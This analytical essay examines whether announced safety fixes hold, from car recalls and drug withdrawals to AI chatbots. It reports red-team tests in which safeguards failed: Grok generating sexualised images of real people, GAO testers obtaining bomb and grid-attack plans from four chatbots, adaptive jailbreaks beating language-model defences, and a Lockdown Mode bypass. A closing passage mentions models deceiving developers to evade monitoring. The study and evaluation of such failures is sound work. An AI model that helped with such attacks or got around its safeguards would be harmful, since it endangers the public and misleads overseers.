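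The second recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. This fix is easy to check and should hold as long as Waymo leaves it in place. Waymo implied that the cars could handle closed lanes when it sent them back after the first recall. That turned out to be wrong, but an implied claim is harder to score than a written one because Waymo could say it never promised a perfect record.

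### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. NHTSA spent two years examining roughly 1,000 crashes in which Autopilot was on. It found that the system gave drivers a false sense of security and was easy to misuse, according to ABC17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*. On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars.

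Tesla's remedy was a software update that added warnings and controls. According to the wording quoted by Teslarati, a driver who repeatedly failed to show "continuous and sustained driving responsibility" would eventually lose the use of Autosteer, the steering function. Tesla promised stronger encouragement to pay attention, but it set no target for the level of misuse or the number of crashes.

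In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query and listed 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. But 20 crashes among about two million cars can't refute a promise that the update would encourage drivers to pay attention, and they don't show whether crashes became more or less common. To determine that, NHTSA would need to know how many miles people drove with Autopilot on before and after the update.

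The agency's own test of the cars is more informative. Engineers blocked the camera inside the car and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings to the driver began, PropertyCasualty360 reported. This result applies only to that condition, and the test doesn't cover the update's other changes, such as the suspension of inattentive drivers.

NHTSA also noted that drivers had to opt in to one part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled to believe" there was much analysis proving that the changes would improve safety. The letter he was discussing asked Tesla how many drivers had turned on a new function that slows the car more sharply when Autopilot disengages.

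By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Ordinary recalls fix a much smaller share, because owners have to visit a dealer. But Tesla's figure doesn't measure how many drivers use the software's optional parts or whether they now watch the road. Tesla released more safety updates after the recall, so a later fall in crashes might not be due to the remedy. More than two and a half years after opening the query, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result.

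Another Tesla case ended better. NHTSA investigated Actually Smart Summon, a feature that lets owners call their cars over by phone, after cars had bumped into obstacles. According to *Tesla Owner Insider*, a Tesla news digest, there were between 97 and 159 incidents, all minor and at low speed, and NHTSA closed the case without a recall because software updates had dealt with the problems. The fix may well have held, but closing an investigation is weaker evidence than a re-test, and NHTSA had also closed its first inquiry into Takata's airbags.

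### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, with a public account on his social network X. At the end of 2025, people began using it in large numbers to alter photographs of women, and some of children, so that they appeared undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced between 29 December and 8 January. About 65% were sexualised, including 101 images of children. From this sample, the group estimated that Grok had produced more than three million sexualised images in total, according to The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*.

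In early January, a post from Grok's own account said that "lapses in safeguards" had been found and that urgent fixes were under way (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). X made a firmer claim on 14 January, announcing that it had "implemented technological measures" to stop Grok from editing images of real people in revealing clothing (Euronews, 2026). X does not seem to have published test results with the announcement.

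To check the fix, nine Reuters journalists (2026) uploaded ordinary clothed photographs of themselves to the Grok chatbot and asked for sexualised versions. Between 14 and 16 January the chatbot complied with 45 of 55 requests, or 82%, according to dev.ua. In 31 cases the reporters had told it that the person pictured was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the images would be used to humiliate someone. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, also found that people could still make sexualised images with Grok after the announcement. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reported that X and xAI did not address Reuters' detailed questions.

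Reuters reported on 3 February that the chatbot was still producing such images. X's measures might still have been taking effect when the first tests began, on the day of the announcement, but such a delay would not explain the whole period up to 3 February.

Reuters also found that part of the fix had worked. Grok's public account on X was no longer producing "the same flood of sexualized imagery". This is the clearest case here of an announced AI fix that held up to an outside check. However, Reuters did not establish that the account had stopped producing such images entirely, and its check covered only the first few weeks.

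Reuters described the measures as curbs on Grok's public output. X's claim was largely true if read that way, but false if taken to mean that Grok could no longer undress people in photographs. Grok's public account was probably the worse problem for victims, because strangers saw the pictures at once, but a user could still make an image in private and post it elsewhere.

One plausible reason for the difference is that X could restrict what a single public account did without improving the underlying model's ability to recognise abuse. The private chatbot still relied on the model to assess each request, and Reuters' reporters found that it did this badly even when they said outright that the request was harmful.

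Reuters' 82% can't be compared with CCDH's 65%, because Reuters measured the share of hostile requests that succeeded, while CCDH measured the share of all Grok's images that were sexualised. If CCDH had drawn another random sample of 20,000 images in February, it could have measured how much the curbs had reduced that share.

### ChatGPT and claims of mitigation

In October 2025 OpenAI stated that it had mitigated serious mental health issues connected with ChatGPT. "Mitigated" could mean anything from a slight improvement to a near cure. OpenAI did not say how much less severe the issues had become, so a single bad conversation afterwards would not refute the claim. OpenAI then published its own data. A company can measure such issues better than anyone else because it holds the conversations, but outsiders can't repeat the count without them.

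The best-known outside test from that period also doesn't show whether OpenAI's later fix worked, because its results were published in August, two months before the company's statement. CCDH researchers posed as three 13-year-olds and discussed self-harm, eating disorders and drugs with ChatGPT, using 20 prepared prompts for each. *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025) reports that they got harmful advice about half the time, which is evidence that ChatGPT needed a fix.

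Running the same 60 prompts again would be cheap. A good result would be only modest evidence, because OpenAI could have trained its model on those exact questions, but a bad result would be hard to dismiss. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, wrote in August that much of what people know about such conversations still came from short studies or from the companies themselves. Short studies are especially limited for mental health, because harm may build up over months of use.

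OpenAI has made other fixes in response to outsiders. It added safeguards after a June 2026 report by Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses. By November it had also patched a bypass of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting with tighter security. The bypass would refute a claim that Lockdown Mode blocked such attacks before the patch, but not a claim that it made them harder. Neither the bypass nor Mindgard's report can show whether OpenAI's fixes work, because both came before them.

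Other developers answer critics similarly. After CCDH reported that eight of ten chatbots had helped testers who posed as teenagers planning violence, several companies said that updates made since the tests had changed their chatbots' responses, according to SOFX. They may be right, but once a company announces an update, the public argument often ends and the new version doesn't get the scrutiny the old one did. OpenAI also objected that the testers had used adversarial tactics designed to get past its safeguards. That objection is fair unless OpenAI had claimed that the safeguards would stop people who want to do harm.

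### Covert tests of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most used chatbots, in spring 2026. It published the results on 18 November as *Artificial Intelligence*. GAO staff randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, an attack with a homemade bomb or an attack on the electrical grid.

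Testers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In less than 12 hours, each chatbot produced an attack plan that GAO judged feasible, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). Company officials generally replied that they would keep improving safety.

The time limit makes this result more useful than most, because re-tests of research defences show little about how hard it is to misuse a product on sale. GAO's staff used the same products as the public and needed less than half a day for each. A claim in spring 2026 that those safeguards would stop a determined person would have been false.

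However, GAO did not set out to test a particular fix, and no company seems to have claimed that its chatbot could never help plan an attack, so the results don't count as four failed claims. GAO also identified the chatbots only by letter when it reported what each had produced. Outsiders therefore can't match a result to a company's promises, or check next year whether the chatbot that gave a particular plan has stopped doing so.

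How safe a chatbot seems also depends on the request. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, put one harmful request to four chatbots in May and June 2026. Gemini complied, Claude refused every version, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it could start, and ChatGPT fell in between. In longer conversations on a range of harms, roughly one attack in three succeeded. GAO had obtained an attack plan from Claude only weeks earlier, so someone who saw only its refusals in this audit might have overestimated its safeguards.

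### Why nobody can calculate a base rate

Calculating a base rate for AI fixes would require a full list of announced fixes and a check of whether each one worked, made after a similar length of time. For cars, NHTSA's recall filings provide part of that list, so anyone can compare what Waymo or Tesla claimed with what happened next.

No comparable register covers chatbots and image tools. Their makers announce fixes in blog posts, social media posts and replies to reporters. Many changes probably go unannounced, and some announced fixes attract no attention. Journalists, regulators or campaign groups chose to pursue the cases above, usually because something had already gone wrong, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often announced fixes fail.

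Records of failures are patchy too. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) found a lack of independent safety testing and incident reporting for commercial chatbots. The US veterans' health system has a national centre for patient safety, but VA OIG inspectors found no AI-specific way to report safety problems caused by AI-written documents there. If an AI tool at a veterans' hospital kept making an error after its maker's fix, staff would have had no obvious place to record that the fix had failed.

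Developers also replace their models within months, which shortens the follow-up. In the drug studies, half the affected drugs had their first safety event more than four years after approval, while an AI fix may be followed for less than four months. GAO published its results about half a year after its tests, which gave the companies plenty of time to change their products. Once a model is withdrawn, its undiscovered failures can no longer be observed, and a researcher has to decide whether the same fix in the next model is a new claim or a continuation of the old one. Counting each model separately would produce many short-lived successes.

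Re-tests are also rare, and few of them repeat the original measurement. Reuters, CCDH, GAO and Steel and colleagues all used different requests and definitions of success, so their percentages cannot be meaningfully combined. Because so many companies promise only to do better, judging a fix requires someone other than the developer to run the same test before and after it.

Austin came closest to this by accident. The school district had cameras on its buses years before Waymo's problem appeared. They recorded every passing driver the same way, and Waymo had no control over them. But by mid-January they had caught only 24 violations by Waymo's cars, and nobody has published how many times the cars stopped correctly.

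## What predicts that a fix will fail, and how far to believe a new claim

Nobody has counted how often announced fixes for AI products fail, so anyone judging a new one has to use a failure rate from another field. The main rates reported so far range from 0.2% to 100%.

| Fixes or claims followed | What counted as a failure | Share | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexchin: 528 new drugs, Canada | Withdrawal | 4.2% | 3 to 23 years |
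| Downing and colleagues: 222 new drugs, US | Withdrawal, boxed warning or safety communication | 32.0% | About a decade |
| Mooghali and colleagues: 52 cancer drugs, US | The same, plus ordinary new warnings | 69.2% | At least 4 years |
| Ford: cars logged as repaired, by recall | Correct software missing | 1–14% | One check, often years after the repair |
| Yin and colleagues: sampled bug fixes in operating systems | Incorrect fix that affected users | 14.8–24.4% | Varied |
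| Fixes for 3,094 open-source vulnerabilities | Incomplete fix, with a later change that mentions it | About 7% | Varied; typically six months to the correction |
| Woo and colleagues: 8,100 open-source patches | Later change to the same lines, apparently for security | 3.0% | Varied; typically two months to the correction |
| Qi and colleagues: fixes for 25,113 open-source vulnerabilities | Incomplete fix, with the later patch in the same record | 2.6% | Varied, up to May 2025 |
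| Open-source fixes on GitHub, 2019–2025 | Public report that the fix was incomplete | 0.2% | 90 days |
| Open-source fixes on GitHub, 2026 | Public report that the fix was incomplete | 2.3% | 90 days |
| Afonso and colleagues: 906 npm patches | Original attack still worked | 10.4% | One re-test |
| Athalye and colleagues: 9 image defences | Broken completely or partly | 7 of 9 | One re-test |
| Tramèr and colleagues: 13 image defences | Weaker than claimed | 13 of 13 | One re-test |
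| Nasr and colleagues: 12 language-model defences | Bypassed by an adaptive attack | 12 of 12 | One re-test |
| Stone: 24 flaws under attack in 2020 | Closely related to an earlier disclosed flaw | 6 of 24 | One year of attacks |

The last row is a backward count, with attacks as its denominator, so it should be compared only with other backward counts. Stone later found that at least nine of the 18 flaws exploited in the first half of 2022 were variants of previously patched flaws. The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities* covers all 41 flaws found that year. With numbers this small, the apparent rise since 2020 could be chance.

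Withdrawal is the clearest definition of failure in the table, and withdrawal rates from different countries are fairly similar. Lexchin cites 2.9% for 548 drugs approved in the United States from 1975 to 1999, and 5.5% for 289 approved in Europe from 1999 to 2009. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, a review of the world literature, puts the rate below 2% for American approvals from 1950 to 2011. Warnings are more open to interpretation. Entwistle and colleagues cite an estimate that a new drug has a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal over 25 years. Downing and colleagues found a much higher rate, 32%, over a much shorter period, probably because they also counted safety communications.

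Three of the patch studies counted roughly the same thing, first patches that left part of the hole open. Their figures of 7%, 3.0% and 2.6% are comparable, with the caveat that each team could see only failures that had left a certain kind of trace. The npm figure comes from running attacks, so it doesn't belong in an average with those three. The re-tests of AI defences all check whether skilled people who know a defence can beat it. Ford's figures have no counterpart in the table, because they measure only whether dealers did the work.

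### Features that recur in failed claims

Several features recur in the failed claims, but a feature predicts failure only if it is more common among fixes that failed than among fixes that held. For most of these features, nobody has made that comparison.

The best-supported predictor that a fix will fail is an opponent who can adapt to it. Most of the twelve language-model defences had reported attack success near zero, but adaptive attacks then beat most of them more than 90% of the time. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compares non-adaptive and adaptive attacks on one defence, which screens a model's inputs and outputs. On Qwen, an open-weight model, the defence let through 9.7% of non-adaptive attacks and 45.0% of adaptive ones. Attackers' interest also matters in ordinary software, where fixes for flaws already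 under attack were followed by notices of failure at about four times the usual rate.

Another paper titled *SoK*, from February 2026, also gives figures for fixes that only the fixer had tested, on known inputs. It describes a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. Two AI tools wrote patches that passed every automatic check, but people who read those patches judged 20 of 53 (38%) from one tool and 26 of 57 (46%) from the other to be wrong. Some had missed the root cause. Others stopped the crash but changed what the program did, such as one that produced the wrong colours at the edges of an image, so not all of the wrong patches left a hole open. The more accurate systems in the contest tended to try several attacks on each patch, or to run the patched program on many new inputs.

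Independent checking seems to help with human-written patches too. Of the 557 supplements that Woo and colleagues found, 300 (54%) came from someone who had not written the first patch. This is weaker evidence, because the count leaves out patches that other developers examined and found sound.

The most direct numbers, Ford's 1% to 14%, are for repairs that were recorded as complete but not done correctly. The DC-10's missing support plate is the deadliest case. Car Dealership Guy lists a more ordinary one among Ford's latest recalls, 18,124 Escapes whose power windows may press too hard on an obstruction because of an incorrect earlier repair. This risk matters most when many people have to install a fix one copy at a time. A chatbot's developer can change a filter centrally but still has to check that it is running everywhere.

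Skydel and colleagues cite studies linking faster drug approvals to more safety events afterwards, and Entwistle and colleagues cite one in which drugs from accelerated pathways were 3.5 times as likely to get a boxed warning. Speed may not be the cause, because regulators speed up approval of drugs for serious illnesses, and doctors may accept more dangerous drugs for those patients.

Only individual cases support the idea that a fix is more likely to fail if it treats the symptom and leaves the cause. AECL improved the Therac-25's switches without showing that a switch had caused the overdose, and Linux developers dealt with an invalid pointer when the underlying problem was two parts of the kernel interfering with each other. Stone adds two flaws from 2022, one in Windows and one in Chromium, the code underneath Google's Chrome browser. In both, developers had blocked the route that the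 demonstration attack took, and attackers reached the same flaw by another route. These cases don't establish how often fixes that treat symptoms fail, and some may work for years.

Developers also miss other places with the same flaw, as when a Linux patch covered several file systems but not tmpfs. Qi and colleagues found 30 vulnerabilities that needed separate patches at different places in the same version of a program. They explain that a report often identifies only one way to attack the program, so the developer patches that one first. But developers also split repairs on purpose to keep each change small. Liu and colleagues searched the Linux kernel for overlooked copies and found only two. Either such oversights are rarer than the anecdotes suggest, or the search missed most of them because it relied on near-identical changes.

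The last feature that predicts failure is a claim broader than its evidence. AECL calculated the improvement for one cause of overdoses but announced it for the whole machine. OxyContin's first label relied on how intact tablets release the drug, even though people crushed them. Grok's public account on X did well in tests, while its private chatbot did badly. These are only a few cases, but the pattern makes sense because a claim that covers more situations has more ways to be false.

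Some apparent warning signs are less useful. Patches that later needed a supplement did not change significantly more functions than patches that didn't, according to Woo and colleagues, and veterans wrote almost all of the first patches that introduced new vulnerabilities. Even a thorough fix can be undone later. Developers fixed a flaw in WebKit, Apple's browser engine, in 2013, and a re-test in 2014 would have correctly passed the fix. But they accidentally undid it in 2016, and attackers were exploiting the flaw by 2022.

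### What a passed re-test is worth

Suppose someone starts with a belief *p* that a fix holds, and a re-test has a probability *c* of catching a fix that doesn't. If sound fixes always pass, Bayes' rule gives the belief after a pass:

belief after a pass = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

The numerator is the share of fixes that are sound, all of which pass. The denominator is that share plus the share of fixes that are bad but still pass.

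If 940 of 1,000 software patches are sound, a re-test that catches 80% of the 60 bad ones will stop 48 and let 12 through. Of the 952 patches that pass, 940 are sound, so passing the re-test raises the probability that a patch is sound from 94% to 98.7%.

If only 100 of 1,000 defences of the kind that adaptive attacks usually beat are sound, the same re-test rejects 720 of the 900 bad ones and passes the other 180, along with all 100 sound ones. So a defence that passes has a 36% chance of being sound, up from 10% before the re-test. That is a large gain, but the defence is still more likely to be bad than good.

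If a re-test catches only 10% of bad fixes, 810 of the 900 bad ones pass. The chance that a fix works then rises only from 10% to 11% when it passes, so passing the test is little evidence that it works.

The rule is simpler in odds. A pass multiplies the odds that the fix holds by 1/(1 − *c*), which is 5 for the good re-test and about 1.1 for the poor one. The number of tests a developer ran matters only through its effect on *c*, so running ten thousand old attacks may catch fewer bad fixes than having one expert test for a week.

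Announcements rarely give *c*, but a tester can estimate it by planting failures, as in the re-test of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, where the original attack found only 60% of them. Qi and colleagues measured something similar for seven vulnerability-detection models, using code that still had a hole after an incomplete fix and code that developers had since fixed fully. One model, CodeBERT, flagged 10% of the code with a hole and about 8% of the fixed code, so a pass from CodeBERT would raise a 10% belief that a fix worked to only 10.3%. The team left out large language models because they could have seen the answers in training, but those models may do much better.

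A sound fix can fail a re-test because CodeBERT raises false alarms or because human testers make mistakes. For example, the first version of the Ensemble re-test had a bug that allowed changes ten times too large. A failed re-test is therefore strong evidence against a fix only if someone has checked the test. Afonso and colleagues checked theirs by inspecting 100 of their npm attacks that had passed automatic checks, and all 100 were genuine.

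The value of *c* also depends on the claim. If a tester replays one old attack against a patch, *c* may be close to 100% for the claim "this attack is blocked" but only 20% for the claim "this flaw is gone".

### No failures in 300 trials

Developers often report no failures in some number of trials. Statisticians interpret such results with the rule of three. The true failure rate after *n* trials without a failure could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 trials.

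The rule estimates the highest failure rate *r* at which *n* independent trials without a failure would still be unsurprising. The chance of such a run is (1 − *r*)*ⁿ*. Setting this to 5%, the usual threshold for surprise, gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With a failure rate of 1%, a developer would see no failures in 300 trials about 5% of the time.

*False Floors* (2026), a study of safety measures for language models, reports no successful attacks against four defences. It gives 130, 70 and 10 as possible denominators for those zeros, and the highest true success rate consistent with a zero depends on which one is used. The rule of three puts that limit at 2.3% for 130 trials and 4.3% for 70. The rule is inaccurate for very small numbers, but an exact calculation gives a limit of 26% for 10 trials. One automated judge scored all the attacks, so any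 success it missed would have been recorded as a failure.

The rule works well for something like a car part. If an engineer draws 300 repaired cars at random and finds every one sound, at most about 1% of the other repaired cars are likely to be faulty. The rule requires that the trials resemble the cases to come and that one trial's result doesn't depend on another's. Three hundred rewordings of the same ten requests may provide little more evidence than ten trials.

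An attacker violates the first requirement by choosing the next case. The Qwen experiment shows how far off the estimate can then be. In its fixed test, the layered defence failed on 9.7% of 300 harmful requests. Ordinary statistical error on 300 trials would put the true rate between about 7% and 14%, but adaptive attackers succeeded 45.0% of the time. A larger fixed test would have narrowed the range around 10% without moving it closer to 45%.

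*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, distinguishes two tests that developers sometimes confuse. The first uses new attacks from a stated range to test whether the defence generalises across that range. The second uses a fresh attack on the finished defence to test whether its designers have removed its weaknesses or only moved them. The rule of three suits the first test, but the strength of the evidence from the second depends on who attacked the defence, for how long, and what they knew.

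### One claim worked through to a number

Suppose a developer announces that a new filter stops its chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb. This claim is too vague to score as right or wrong, so the first step is to restate it as a prediction that, for the next six months, nobody without special access will get usable instructions with less than a day's work.

The starting probability comes from the record of similar defences. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve, and none survived. A standard cautious estimate adds one imaginary success and one failure, which gives a 1 in 14, or 7%, chance that a defence survives. Those attackers had far more than a day's computing power, so 10% seems a fairer starting point for this narrower claim.

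The developer reports that none of 300 attempts using a published list of jailbreaks succeeded. Nearly every defence that later failed had done well on a similar test, so *c* is perhaps 10%. Belief in the claim rises from 10% to 11%.

Then an outside team that knows how the filter works spends two weeks attacking the product and finds no way past the filter. If such a team would get past a bad filter 80% of the time, the probability that the filter works rises to 38%.

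A second outside team also fails to break the filter. This team uses much the same methods as the first, and any bad filter that remains has already survived those methods. If the team's chance of catching a bad filter is therefore 30%, down from the first team's 80%, belief that the filter works rises only to 47%. It would reach 76% if the chance were still 80%. Hiring people with different methods would be better than repeating the same test.

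The result also depends on guesses that reasonable people could dispute. After the first outside team's work, it is 23% with a starting belief of 5%, 38% with 10%, and 70% with 30%. The 38% falls to 20% if the team had only a 50% chance of catching a bad filter. These figures are too uncertain to quote to a decimal place. The calculation is still useful because it shows that the 300 clean attempts barely changed the result, and that the debate should focus on the starting belief and the outside team's skill.

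### Choosing the reference class

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two ways of making a forecast. People who take the inside view study the case at hand, such as a filter's design and its builders' talent, while people who take the outside view ask how similar cases turned out. Kahneman illustrated the difference with a textbook he had helped write. The team expected to finish fairly soon. One member knew of similar teams that had taken far longer or given up, but he had not used that knowledge in his own forecast until Kahneman asked him about it.

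Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large building projects run over budget, developed the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a group of finished projects, looks at how their results varied, and places the new project within that range. Details of the new project can justify moving it up or down only if there is evidence that such details affected past results.

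The first step, choosing a class, is the hardest for safety claims. Confidence in the bomb filter starts at about 94% if it counts as a software fix, but at about 10% if it counts as a language-model defence. The same good re-test raises these figures to 98.7% and 36%, so the choice of class matters more than the re-test.

It is sensible to choose a class by asking why its members failed. A patch repairs a flaw at a known place in the code, and it can be exact once the developer understands the flaw. A filter has to recognise a dangerous request in any wording an attacker can invent, so the bomb filter belongs with the defences. A claim by the same company to have fixed a bug that let users read each other's conversations would belong with the patches. Some AI fixes belong in neither group. Ordinary program code that stops a chatbot from revealing a stored password has done much better than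 a model told to keep the secret, but the evidence comes from one experiment.

Narrower classes resemble the new case more closely but usually contain fewer examples. Cross-site scripting is an exception, with 1,034 patches, only five of which needed a supplement. A developer's own record is usually far too short to give a useful estimate. Even if three earlier fixes all held, the true failure rate could be as high as 63%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

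People with something at stake will also pick the class of past cases that suits them. The developer will mention its reliable patches, and a critic will mention Grok. It helps if they agree on the class before anyone sees the test results. If they can't agree, an honest assessment gives the answer for both classes and explains why they differ.

The outside view can mislead because future fixes may not resemble past ones in the same class. The share of open-source fixes publicly reported as incomplete within 90 days rose from 0.2% to 2.3% in 2026, probably because people searched harder, with AI tools as one likely reason. A fix that would have survived for three years in 2020 may now survive for three months. Older survival rates are therefore likely to be too high for fixes that someone is trying to defeat. They can also be too low when a developer finds a better kind of fix. Adversarial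 training was an exception among image defences, and anyone who judged it only by its class would have been wrong. Treating it as an exception was justified because it kept most of its claimed strength as other researchers continued to attack it.

### Does scepticism punish candour?

A developer that looks for its own failures and publishes them will appear to have more failures than one that doesn't. Ford's audit led to a string of embarrassing recalls, while carmakers that published no such audit had nothing similar to announce. If customers and reporters trust a company less for disclosing its failures, other companies will learn not to publish theirs.

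Counting announcements can make careful developers look careless. According to Qi and colleagues, ImageMagick has one vulnerability with several patches for every 3.2 fixes, compared with one for every 17.8 in Linux. Much of the difference reflects careful upkeep, because ImageMagick's developers maintain several versions of the program at once and often have to patch each version separately.

Candid developers fare better under the calculation above than under a raw count. The factor of five can apply when a developer lets outsiders attack the product and publishes how hard they tried, but reporting only a clean internal test justifies a factor near one, however good the developer's record looks. A narrow claim also warrants more initial belief than a sweeping one. A failure that a company finds in a thorough search should lower trust less than one that an injured customer finds, because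 the search makes it less likely that many others remain.

That reply persuades only people who do the arithmetic, and most won't. A newspaper can print "Ford recalls cars again" without saying how many cars Ford checked. Developers have reason to fear similar coverage, even if their arithmetic is right.

### Partial fixes that are still worth having

A fix can fall short of what was claimed for it and still prevent a lot of harm. Adaptive attacks on Qwen succeeded 74.3% of the time without the layered defence and 45.0% of the time with it. The 45.0% rate would disprove any claim that the defence had stopped jailbreaks, but removing it would make the model easier to abuse.

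The objection is right, but it concerns how much good a fix does, not how likely the claim about it is to be true. Suppose a hazard injures 100 people a year, and a new fix has a 36% chance of removing it completely and a 64% chance of only halving it (invented figures). The fix would prevent 68 injuries a year on average, even though the claim that it solves the problem is probably false. People should install it unless it is very costly or creates a new danger.

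Software developers do this deliberately when they release a workaround, a temporary measure that reduces the danger while they prepare the full fix. In 2023, Chamilo, a program for running online courses, had a flaw that let attackers upload harmful files. Its developers first blocked direct access to the upload folders, then added a proper filter for uploads 16 days later. Qi and colleagues point out that workarounds can disrupt normal use, so users should drop them once the full fix arrives.

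Partial fixes have drawbacks that their makers may not mention. On Qwen, the simplest defence reduced attack success by 11.7 percentage points for each percentage point of harmless requests it wrongly refused. The layered defence, which blocked the most attacks, reduced attack success by only 2.9 points for each. After OxyContin became harder to crush, many users switched to heroin.

Describing a partial fix as complete adds to the danger, because people stop guarding against the harm that remains. The staff at Yakima dismissed an overdose partly because AECL had told them that the machine was 100,000 times safer. If AECL had said that it had corrected one possible cause and was still looking for others, the hospital would have had the same modified machine but more reason to suspect it.

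## Rules that make safety claims checkable

A developer that tests its own fix also decides how much to publish about the tests. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that limit this freedom for the makers of the most powerful AI models, and the European Union has begun to enforce its own law. These laws will help with the problem of failed claims if they expose failures sooner than customers, reporters and injured patients have.

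### Penalties for false statements

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. A frontier developer is one that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escapes control.

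Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how they handle such risks, and must not mislead anyone about whether they follow it. Only California's attorney general can sue. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in that group.

New York copied the wording in its RAISE Act. As amended by the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the act sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

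Neither law would have applied to most of the failed AI claims described so far. X's announcement about Grok's images and Waymo's assurance about school buses didn't concern catastrophic risk in this sense. Ordinary bombs aren't on the list of weapons either, so a developer could probably lie about a filter for bomb-making instructions without breaking SB 53.

Both laws also exempt statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the state's legislators amended the bill to add this exemption and lower the maximum fine from $10 million.

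Rules on safety claims usually exempt honest mistakes because a developer can't know about an attack that nobody has invented yet. Nearly all the teams whose image defences Tramèr and colleagues broke acknowledged that the attacks worked, which suggests their original claims were honest. If the law fined a company every time an outsider beat a defence it had described as effective, its lawyers would stop it from describing defences at all, and outsiders would lose the test results they need to check its claims.

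The exemption's drawback is that it covers the most common kind of failed claim. But a developer qualifies only if its claim was both sincere and reasonable. AECL may have believed its 1985 claim about the Therac-25, but the claim was hardly reasonable while the company was unsure what had caused the accident.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law and can act against deceptive claims about almost any product. In November 2024 it settled a case against Evolv, which sells walk-through scanners called Express to schools and stadiums. The FTC alleged that Evolv had deceptively claimed the scanners would detect all weapons without mistaking personal items for them, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Continues Efforts Against Deceptive AI Practices* (2024). Evolv had insisted that Express was not a metal detector. The complaint, quoted by the digital-rights group EFF,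 called this "solely a marketing distinction" because the scanners detect only metal. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, described the first charge as making "false and unsubstantiated claims" about how well Express worked. For safety claims, "unsubstantiated" matters more than "false". Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so the agency can win by showing that the evidence was missing, without proving that the product failed, and good faith is no defence. This kind of rule suits an announcement like X's, which came without test results, better than SB 53 does.

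Enforcement is still slow. The BBC reported in 2023 that a student in Utica, New York, had been stabbed in October 2022 with a knife that an Evolv scanner had missed. The FTC acted two years after the stabbing. Purdue's affiliate pleaded guilty in 2007 over marketing that had begun in 1995. Penalties probably help most before a company makes a claim, because they give its lawyers a reason to ask the engineers what they tested. The Evolv order may help in this way, since it bars the company from misrepresenting "testing, or the results of any testing."

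### Reporting incidents

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York will require developers to report an incident within 72 hours. The governor had proposed 15 days, and only for incidents that had definitely happened, but legislators won a stricter rule, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form "a reasonable belief" that one has.

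When a reporting deadline starts may matter more than how many days it allows. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL spent weeks looking for a cause and never became certain of one. If the deadline ran from discovery, a company in that position could argue that it had discovered nothing yet. Under New York's rule, the patient's injuries and the machine's odd behaviour might well have been enough to start the deadline.

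*New York's RAISE Act* (2026), by the law firm Burgher Gray, warns that some incidents are hard to diagnose within the 72-hour reporting limit and that the law seems to offer no protection for preliminary reports that turn out to be wrong. However, the law lets developers file an amended report, and its exemption for reasonable, good-faith statements should cover many early mistakes about catastrophic risk. Explicit protection would still be better, because a company that fears punishment for a wrong first report will put as little in it as possible.

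A larger weakness is the definition of an incident, which is the same in both states. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts once it has happened. The only category that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

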